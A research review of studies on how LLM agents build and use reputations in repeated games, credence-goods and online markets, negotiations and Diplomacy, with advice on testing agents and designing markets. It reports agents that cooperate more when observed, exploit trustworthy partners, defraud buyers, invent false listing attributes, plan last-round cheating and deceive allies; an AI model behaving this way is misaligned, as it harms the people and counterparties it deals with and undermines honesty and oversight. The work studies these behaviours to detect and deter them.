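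Much of the difference from CoopEval probably comes from what a good reputation meant in each experiment. De Melo and colleagues gave the models a plain label describing a partner that stayed for the whole match, so a good label suggested that the same partner would repay cooperation. In CoopEval, the partner left after one round, so any repayment had to come from strangers, who might misjudge the model's record. Those strangers were other self-interested models, while de Melo's scripted partners followed fixed rules. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

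The scripts are also the main weakness of the October study, because the scripted partners never adapted to a model's tendency to forgive or retaliate, as a real partner might.

### Whether agents behave better when observed

If an agent cooperates only to protect its reputation, it should defect when nobody will find out. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SODE* with five small open-weight models. Three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo-3-7B-Think), and two were ordinary chat models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B). Each trial was a single prisoner's dilemma against a stranger with a public score between −5 and 5. In half of the trials, the researchers told the model that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half they said the choice was anonymous.

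| Measure, from 1,000 trials | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with strangers of high rather than low reputation | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when observed | 12 points | 4 points |

The reasoning models behaved somewhat better when observed, as a maximiser concerned for its reputation would. In private, they sometimes defected slightly more against a stranger with a perfect score of 5 than against one with a score of 4. Jung and colleagues read this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners when doing so can't harm the models' own reputations.

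The chat models' smaller response isn't evidence that they are more trustworthy, because an agent that ignored the instruction would act the same way whether or not anyone was watching, just as a trustworthy agent would. A separate test paired Llama with scripted partners for 50 matches of 30 rounds under each version of the partner's rule. Llama cooperated 28 percentage points more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, which makes it easy to exploit.

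In the same test, some reasoning models defected because they calculated the payoff of only one round. Jung and colleagues added a sentence telling the model that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total payoff. For Qwen3-8B, this widened the gap between its cooperation with generous and with extortionate partners from 53 to 80 points. A cooperation rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and an owner who rewrites the instructions may change how the agent behaves.

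The observation test had no later rounds, so the models could not benefit from a good reputation and had only the researchers' statement as evidence that anyone would see their choice. The models were also far smaller than those that companies deploy as agents.

### Learning to earn a reputation

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies small programs that learn by trial and error from their payoffs. Unlike language models, these agents have not been trained on text about reputation. Under the paper's method, COOPER, each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. Before an encounter, the agent adjusts its scores using its neighbours' scores, which serve as gossip. It then chooses a move based on its partner's score and its own standing with its neighbours. Afterwards, it revises the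 partner's score based on their last two encounters. Training adjusts all of these steps to raise the agent's payoff, with no separate reward for having a good reputation.

Song and colleagues placed one COOPER agent among nine agents that defected by default. In their main game, helping lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3 and raises the other agent's by 0.5. The COOPER agent learned to keep helping, the others began to help it in return, and it got a higher payoff than agents trained by the rival methods. When it was at the centre of the network, its good opinion of those that had helped it also spread by gossip, and they started helping one another.

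These defectors were unusually easy to convert, because each was programmed to cooperate with anyone whose score rose above 0.5. Each helpful act raised the score by 0.25, so three acts were enough. If both sides can help at each meeting, the agent loses 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 before it gets anything back. It then gains 0.2 a meeting, so it needs five more meetings to make up the loss. Any two agents met only five or six times in a 50-round match, so converting each defector separately would have left the agent worse off. Gossip changed this, because helping one defector also improved the agent's standing with the others. Helping agents that defected whatever its score would have been a pure loss.

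The COOPER agent wasn't trustworthy in the sense used here. In a mixed group with two agents that always cooperated, it learned to cheat those two slightly more often than the others. According to Song and colleagues, it stopped short of cheating them every time because the news would have spread.

When all ten agents used COOPER and had to invent their own standards, they cooperated about 73 per cent of the time on a network with a few well-connected members. This fell to 47 per cent when agents could spread false gossip. With the same amount of training, cooperation was 40 per cent among 30 agents and 34 per cent among 60. These figures are averages over six training runs.

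Some of the standards the agents invented were also odd. Under one, on a network that connected every agent to every other, cooperating lowered an agent's score and defecting raised it, so pairs alternated between helping each other and both refusing. An agent that cheats once gets 0.5 and then −0.3, for a total of 0.2, which is what it would have got by following the rule (0.2 and then 0). The rule therefore produces some cooperation but doesn't punish cheating.

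### How models judge other people's conduct

Reputation also depends on who is judging, and people increasingly ask language models for advice about one another. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another, and asked whether the first person was good or bad. Nearly all the models agreed that it is good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse, but they disagreed about how to judge people who help or refuse someone with a bad reputation.

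Pires and colleagues explored what this disagreement could lead to by simulating a population of 100 in which everyone applied the same standard and people copied whoever earned more. Recipients of help gained five times what the helper gave up. The table lists four standards that reputation researchers have long studied.

| Standard | Helping a person of bad reputation | Refusing that person | Cooperation, per cent |
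|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24 |

Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Simple standing is better for a trustworthy agent that stops dealing with cheats, because image scoring would count each refusal against it. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

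The ranking changed when people kept their own opinions instead of sharing one public record. Llama 3.3's standard then produced almost no cooperation. Under stern judging, if you refuse someone you think is bad, everyone who thinks well of that person will think badly of you, so each disagreement leads to more disagreements. Image scoring avoids this problem because it ignores the other person's reputation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, supported moderate cooperation in both cases.

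When Pires and colleagues told models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, a standard that does worse than simple standing when reputations are public.

The simulation assumes that people adopt a model's verdict without question, which overstates the model's influence. The models date from early 2025 or before. Their verdicts also varied with the topic and, to a lesser extent, with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested.

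### People facing AI agents

People may take advantage of an AI agent's reputation for cooperating. In 2021, researchers including Jurgis Karpus and Bahador Bahrami of the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich had people play four kinds of social dilemma, telling them that the other player was either a person or an AI. The Next Web's *Study* (2021) reports that participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, so distrust doesn't explain why they exploited it more. They also reported little guilt about doing so. Karpus gave the example of a polite self-driving car that waits at a side road because no driver will let it in, and asked whether it should be made more aggressive.

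*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference in a longer game. Thirty people aged 18 to 29 each played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents, which they were told were a person, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo. Participants cooperated 54 per cent of the time with the supposed person and about 48 per cent with either kind of AI. With the standard payoffs used in the game, an opponent that always cooperated would earn an average of 1.62 a round if labelled a person and 1.43 if labelled an AI, about 12 per cent less.

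This estimate is uncertain because there were so few participants. The difference came mainly from the men, who cooperated 58 per cent of the time with a partner labelled as a person and 42 per cent with one labelled as a rule-based program. When Jiang and colleagues asked which AI was more reliable, 60 per cent chose the one labelled as rule-based, although both were the same model. Labelling an agent as rule-based may make it seem more reliable without making people cooperate with it more.

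Schneier (2026), in *Human Trust of AI Agents*, reproduces the summary of a more recent laboratory study in which people played a number-guessing game for money. Each player in such a game tries to guess a fixed fraction of the average guess, such as two-thirds, so if everyone reasons this through to the end, they all choose zero. Participants chose lower numbers against language models than against people, and more of them chose zero. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to be cooperative.

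Players can't betray anyone in that game, so it can't show whether people still exploit an AI they expect to cooperate. The 2021 and 2025 results both suggest that they do, to differing degrees. An agent known to be benevolent therefore has good reason to make it equally well known that it will stop cooperating with those who cheat it.

### How to test an agent

Tests of whether an agent is trustworthy should include the same game with a hidden ending and with an announced one. In the October 2026 study, the models knew there would be 20 rounds. Against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. With a hidden ending, GPT-5.2 might have looked as reliable as Claude. Testers can also offer an unusually large gain from cheating in one private round, which a patient maximiser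 should take but a trustworthy agent should refuse.

Tests should also vary the agent's partners, with some that always cooperate, some that retaliate, some that always defect and some that learn during the match. The agent should meet each kind both as a long-term partner and as a stranger. An agent that does well only against partners that always cooperate is exploiting them. Switching a partner's label between "person" and "AI" without changing its behaviour would also show whether the agent treats the two differently.

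Testers should report an agent's earnings alongside its cooperation rate, because the same rate can produce very different earnings. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an agent that cooperates in half of its rounds averages 4 a round if its partner always cooperates and 0.5 if its partner always defects. Testers should also record the partner's earnings, because an agent can raise its own score by lowering everyone else's.

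Small tests can easily miss real differences between agents. If one agent cooperates in 90 per cent of last rounds and another in 80 per cent, a tester needs about 200 matches with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Longer matches don't help, since each match has only one last round.

Finally, a model may recognise a textbook game and give the textbook answer. The models Tewolde and colleagues tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma, possibly because it is so common in their training data. De Melo and colleagues disguised the game as a choice between a green and a blue project, but the newer models still named tit-for-tat when explaining their moves. One check is to change the payoffs so that cooperating is always best for the agent. The newer models always cooperated in that version, but the older ones did so only about 60 per cent of the time, so they hadn't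 fully understood the payoffs. Another check is to put the original payoffs into an unfamiliar setting, such as a dispute over shared warehouse space, and see whether the agent behaves the same way.

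## Whether honest AI agents win in markets and negotiations

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player learns after every round whether its partner cooperated. But buyers in real markets often can't tell whether a seller was honest, and negotiators may turn down an honest partner because they hope for a better offer. Several studies from 2026 put LLM agents in such markets and negotiations, and honesty often earned them little.

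### Buyers that look mainly at the price

Someone who takes a car to a garage often can't tell whether it needed the repair on the bill. Economists call services like this credence goods. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for these services in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both the experts and the buyers.

Four experts competed for four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts could tell which. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either kind of problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only small ones. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market got 1.60. Experts announced a price for each treatment, but they could give the cheap one and charge for the expensive one.

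Erlei and Meub told some experts to maximise their own payoff, some to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and some to maximise the joint payoff of both. They gave the rest no goal. In single-round markets, buyers stayed away from every kind of expert except those maximising the joint payoff, whose prices were very low. When the markets lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers took part. The table gives averages from 15 of these longer markets per condition, in which buyers couldn't recognise an expert from one round to the next.

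| Experts' goal | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Expert's profit per round | Profit per round if buyers can see the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 99.8% | 2.04 | 0.69 |
| Own payoff | 100% | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| Fairness | 1.7% | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| Joint payoff | 6.4% | −0.82 | 0.31 |

Experts got away with fraud because buyers chose low prices without working out what an expert could gain by cheating. Suppose a solved problem is worth 10 to a customer. An honest expert spends an average of 4 on a treatment, while a cheat that always uses the cheap treatment spends 2. The honest expert charges 7 for big problems and 3 for small ones, an average of 5, and the cheat charges everyone 4. The honest expert's customers gain 10 − 5 = 5 on average. The cheat solves only half of its customers' problems, so they gain an average of 5 − 4 = 1, less than they would get by staying out.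 But buyers who compare only prices all go to the cheat. The honest expert can't win them back by cutting its prices, because it breaks even at an average of 4 and the cheat can go down to 2.

Honesty pays better than cheating once enough buyers look for it. If a share x of buyers choose the honest expert and the rest choose the cheat, the honest expert earns x for every buyer in the market and the cheat earns 2(1 − x), so honesty pays better when x is above two-thirds. An honest expert with no honest rivals could charge up to 8.40 on average, the price at which its customers would do no better than by staying out of the market. At that price, honesty would pay better even if only 31 per cent of buyers looked for it.

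The last column of the table shows the results when experts had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. Under this rule, fair-minded experts earned more than self-interested ones, and their profit rose to 1.15 a round when buyers could also recognise individual experts. But all the experts in a market had the same goal, so honest and dishonest ones never competed for the same buyers. The experts that maximised the joint payoff lost money mainly because they charged so little, and an expert can be honest without doing that.

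Letting buyers recognise individual experts did little to reduce fraud. Self-interested experts still gave the cheap treatment for every big problem, and experts without a goal did so 87 per cent of the time. Buyers facing self-interested experts earned much less when they could recognise them, 55 in total compared with 160 in the anonymous markets. Much of this gap in earnings may be due to chance. The cheap treatment works only on small problems, which should be half of the total, but the reported prices and earnings imply that it solved about seven in ten problems in the anonymous markets and about half in the others.

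Erlei and Meub summarise an earlier experiment in which Erlei (2025) let human experts delegate their decisions to an LLM agent whose goal the customers could read. Experts who cared about their customers could then outcompete self-interested ones. When customers couldn't read the goal, they trusted the LLM agents less than human experts.

### Before a record exists and in the last round

Buyers can't use ratings to judge a seller that has no record yet, and ratings don't deter a seller that is about to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines both situations in a simulation of online selling. GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version five times.

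A high-quality product cost 4 to make, sold for 8 and was worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost 2, sold for 3 and was worth 4. A seller that passed off a low-quality product as high-quality made a profit of 6, compared with 4 for an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer lost 4. Sellers had 18 to spend each round, enough to make nine fakes for a profit of 54 or four high-quality products for a profit of 16.

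Every round, the researchers also asked the sellers what they would do in hypothetical situations, without adding these questions to the sellers' memories. When buyers couldn't see a seller's history, an average of 43 per cent of the answers favoured selling low quality. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close, every seller said it would switch to low quality. Lei and colleagues compare this with a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44 per cent before sellers left.

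These answers are stated intentions, and the wording may have encouraged some of them. In the question about the last round, sellers had to choose between switching to low quality "to maximize profit" and remaining honest, and they had been told that profit was their only goal. In the market, sellers made about 48 low-quality products in the first round and 10 to 13 in each later one, though they may not have advertised all of these falsely. In their written reasoning, they discussed passing off low-quality goods much more in the last three rounds.

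Over the whole simulation, only about 13 per cent of sales were fakes, and the sellers together earned 1,234. If each seller had sold seven fakes a round, the most the buyers could afford, the sellers would have earned 4,200. They had been told that a better rating might attract more buyers, so they may have sold few fakes to protect their ratings, but buyers bought everything on offer, whatever the ratings.

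A second version of the market let sellers post a deposit of 8, called a warrant, on each product they advertised as high quality. A buyer who received a fake could pay 1 to challenge the claim and collect the 8. A warranted fake earned the seller 6 − 8 = −2 if the buyer challenged it, so honesty was more profitable when buyers challenged more than a quarter of them. Fakes fell to 3 per cent of sales, while sellers' total profits rose to 1,625 and buyers' total gains from 776 to 1,485.

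Warrants were voluntary, and products without them sold just as well, so a maximising seller could have kept selling fakes without a warrant. The improvement therefore depended partly on GPT-4o not doing this. Warrants also helped less after sellers received a message that competitors were cutting prices. The average number of fakes was then 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

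### Penalising lies that nobody can check

Warrants require proof that a claim was false, but a marketplace often has only complaints as evidence. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this case and used data from real catalogues to test it on LLM merchants that wrote their own product listings. The researchers knew each product's true attributes, but the penalty used only complaints.

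Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the attributes that merchants added to their listings were false, despite instructions to be honest. When LLM buyers chose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, the least easily fooled model picked the false one 80 per cent of the time, and the others did so at least 95 per cent of the time.

The penalty, which Yang and colleagues call CARP, lowers a seller's rating by

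c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where r is the seller's current rating from 0 to 1, D is its complaint rate, τ is a rate of complaints that the platform forgives, and c sets the overall severity. The platform estimates τ from the sellers with the fewest complaints, on the assumption that most sellers are nearly honest.

Suppose that 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, 60 per cent of misled buyers complain, and sellers pay a penalty only on the part of their complaint rate above τ, which is 7.5 per cent. An honest seller has a complaint rate of 5 per cent and pays nothing. A seller that misleads a fifth of its customers has a complaint rate of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16 per cent, and pays a penalty on the 8.5 percentage points above τ. A seller can still mislead about 4.5 per cent of its customers without any penalty.

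The term λr makes the penalty heavier for sellers with better ratings. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lies bring fewer complaints. They set λ at about 3.6, so a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with a rating of zero. A platform can't learn the right value of λ from complaints alone, because it doesn't know how many misled buyers kept quiet.

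In the simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96 per cent under three established methods of scoring reputations, and 91 per cent under a flat penalty. CARP also produced the best overall result with all four models tested, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales. It protected buyers partly by reducing sales by low-rated liars.

The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants lied. They lied much less when they also got a note, after their rating fell, telling them to watch their rating and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. The note didn't mention honesty. When the lesson stayed in the merchants' memory, the share of false attributes was 57 and 62 percentage points lower in the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower in the two closed ones, than among merchants that faced no penalty and got a generic note. Without memory,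 merchants started lying again once their ratings recovered.

Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, because merchants still lied when they lost nothing by it. In a real marketplace, the note would have to reach the merchant's agent. A platform can send it, but the agent's owner can decide whether the agent reads it.

### Histories of who cheated

Agents that often trade with each other can keep their own records instead of relying on complaints. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) gave 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 a history of every partner's trades and defections. Each agent could make one of three goods. Every unit it made lowered its payoff by 1, and every unit it consumed of the other two goods raised its payoff by 3. Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours, and an agent that received an offer could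 accept it, reject it, or take the goods and give nothing back.

The researchers compared eight arrangements over 200 rounds. After round 50, they added four programs that always cheated, then four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average total per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Both sides may let a neutral party carry out the trade, so neither can cheat | 1,556 |
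| Changing partners | Agents see public scores, can drop neighbours and ask for new ones | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Agents rely on their own histories and each other's warnings | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Whoever breaks a signed contract pays the victim 6 | 1,130 |
| Public score | Everyone sees a running score for every agent | 1,105 |
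| Complaints | A victim pays 1 to complain and gets 3 if the complaint succeeds | 852 |
| Sanctions | Any agent can pay 1 to make another lose 3 | 685 |

Even with messages only, agents that remembered their partners did fairly well after the cheats arrived. Mediation, much like an escrow service, added protection at no charge, and agents used it for 58 per cent of trades. Contracts had worked best in CoopEval, which enforced them perfectly. Here they needed several steps, and agents broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due. Agents made only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages only.

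The public score may have failed partly because every newcomer started with a perfect score of 1. Each trade then changed the score to 0.9 times its old value, plus 0.1 if the trade succeeded. A cheat could therefore betray six partners in a row and still have a score above 0.5. But agents with the public score were already doing worse before any cheats joined, so this can't be the whole explanation.

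Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats in the mediated market with cheats that ran on the same model as the honest agents. The most damaging version mentioned real trades in private messages and added claims about the other side's motives that nobody could check. Honest agents traded less with one another, and their total fell by 13.3 per cent. But the first, crudest version raised the total by 14 per cent. Each condition was run only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance, including the gap between mediation and changing partners.

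### Trusted but turned down

Others can judge an agent reliable from its good record and still reject its terms. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, measured perceived reliability and acceptance of terms separately. Five LLM agents negotiated a series of 20 projects, each with five issues. A deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's, within 15 rounds. Each agent had a private score for every option and a minimum total it would accept. One agent had the secret goal of making the talks fail.

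After each project, the agents rated how much they trusted one another and carried the ratings forward. By the fifth project, they gave the saboteur their lowest rating in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments in the main setting. But the ratings alone didn't significantly raise the share of projects that ended in a deal. Between 47 and 64.5 per cent still failed, although each had at least one possible deal that would have satisfied all four honest agents and didn't need the saboteur's vote.

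Trust makes a large difference to a proposer's chances, but a trusted proposer still fails most of the time if the saboteur votes against the deal. When an offer met a voter's minimum, the voter accepted it 46 to 58 per cent of the time from a highly trusted proposer and 18.5 to 42 per cent of the time from a distrusted one. If the saboteur votes no, all three other voters have to accept. If they decide independently and each accepts half the time, about the rate for a highly trusted proposer, the deal passes one time in eight. At 30 per cent, within the range for a distrusted proposer, it passes less than 3 per cent of the time.

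The agents' written reasoning suggests why they turned down partners they trusted. One accepted that the proposer was reliable but held out for a deal worth 92 points to it instead of 77. Another assumed that a deal would fail because the saboteur would reject it, even though the honest agents could have passed it on their own.

Instructions on how to use the ratings helped some agents. In groups with one hard bargainer, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in 35.5 to 45 per cent of projects when they had only the ratings. They reached one in 61.5 to 66 per cent when Sarker and colleagues also told them how to use the ratings in proposals and votes. The instructions made no significant difference to agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though these agents were often better at identifying the saboteur.

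Sarker and colleagues call the deals lost in this way the trust–agreement gap. Their experiment leaves out one of the main benefits of being trustworthy. Nobody could break a deal after voting for it, so voters had no reason to prefer a partner that would keep its deals. The ratings measured whether a partner wanted an agreement.

### Agreements in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and they are free to break their agreements. In 2022 János Kramár, Yoram Bachrach and colleagues at DeepMind used the game to study AI agents that could agree on joint plans, and published their results in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*.

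Agents that made agreements and kept them beat agents that couldn't negotiate. But agents that made agreements and then chose their own best move, assuming the others would keep their word, did better still. To defend against this, one kind of agent stopped negotiating with any agent that had broken an agreement with it, and another also tried to harm the offender for the rest of the game. Both reduced the advantage of breaking agreements, but the second reduced it more.

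The team then trained an agent to choose when to break agreements with punishers. It kept more than 99.7 per cent of its agreements and broke the rest mostly late in the game, when the other side could do little to retaliate. That still gave it a slight advantage. Punishing also hurts the punisher, so agents may have an incentive to stop and leave it to others.

Unlike those agents, Meta's Cicero, also published in 2022, talked in ordinary language. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game in an online Diplomacy league. Meta had tried to make its messages honest about its plans, but in 2024 Peter Park and colleagues pointed to cases in which it seemed to have planned to deceive its allies. In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every had language models play one another. OpenAI's o3 won most often and did so by deceiving others, while Claude Opus 4 was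 reluctant to lie and did worse as a result. Duffy ran too few games to rank the models reliably, and Diplomacy players have more to gain from a single betrayal than most traders do.

### Choices for people who deploy agents or run markets

A market can help honest sellers by publishing records in a form that buyers will use. Buyers that look mainly at price could compare the price per solved problem, which in the earlier example is 5 for the honest expert and 4/0.5 = 8 for the cheat. This works only where buyers eventually learn whether the treatment solved the problem, and it won't reveal unnecessary treatment. Records should also show who defected first, so that an agent that refuses to deal with cheats isn't mistaken for a cheat.

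Victims need a reason to report cheating. In the market studied by Lei and colleagues, a buyer who spent 1 on a justified challenge got 8 back. Under Ng and Shen's sanctions, the punisher spent 1 and got nothing back, and that arrangement ranked last. A platform must also avoid punishing honest sellers for mistaken complaints. CARP does this by forgiving the number of complaints that mistakes usually produce.

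The penalty should fall on an agent's owner as well as the agent, because the owner can change how it behaves. In the experiment by Erlei and Meub, one sentence about the agent's goal reduced the share of big problems given the cheap treatment from 100 per cent to less than 2 per cent. An owner could reverse that change after earning a good record, so a rating attached only to a model's name is almost meaningless. Platforms should tie the rating to the owner and reset or discount it when the owner changes the model or its instructions.

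Owners could still start again under a new name. When Lei and colleagues asked sellers to imagine that fraud had ruined their ratings, 63 per cent of answers favoured taking a new identity. Charging for new identities would burden honest newcomers too, so checking who owns each agent may work better if the check is hard to evade.

The most useful step for the owner of an honest agent is to find out what the other side can observe. If buyers see only prices, the owner should offer a warrant, let a mediator carry out the trade or publish the agent's goal in a form they can verify. An agent that negotiates also needs instructions on how to act on its judgments of others. For example, it could accept a good enough offer from a trusted partner when time is short, and check whether a deal can pass without a known saboteur.

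### Standards for trading agents

Giving agents fixed identities across many markets requires common standards. *Trusted AI* (Pentland, 2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China to develop compatible systems for making AI agents in trade and finance trustworthy. Pentland is working on the details with academics from Stanford, Berkeley and MIT. He also reports work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, and large payment companies. He expects faster progress here than on aligning AI with human values in general, because countries already broadly agree on how trade and finance should work. His post doesn't specify any rules that agents would have to follow.

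Companies have already published some technical rules for purchases by AI agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records of what a customer has authorised an agent to buy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced the following month, lets a shop check that Visa has approved a visiting agent. Both make it easier to establish who is responsible for a purchase, but neither checks whether a seller's agent describes its goods honestly.

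ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, comes closer to a shared reputation system. It provides public registers of agents' identities, feedback from those who have dealt with them, and independent checks of their work. But anyone can register a new identity, and the standard leaves it to others to decide which feedback to believe.
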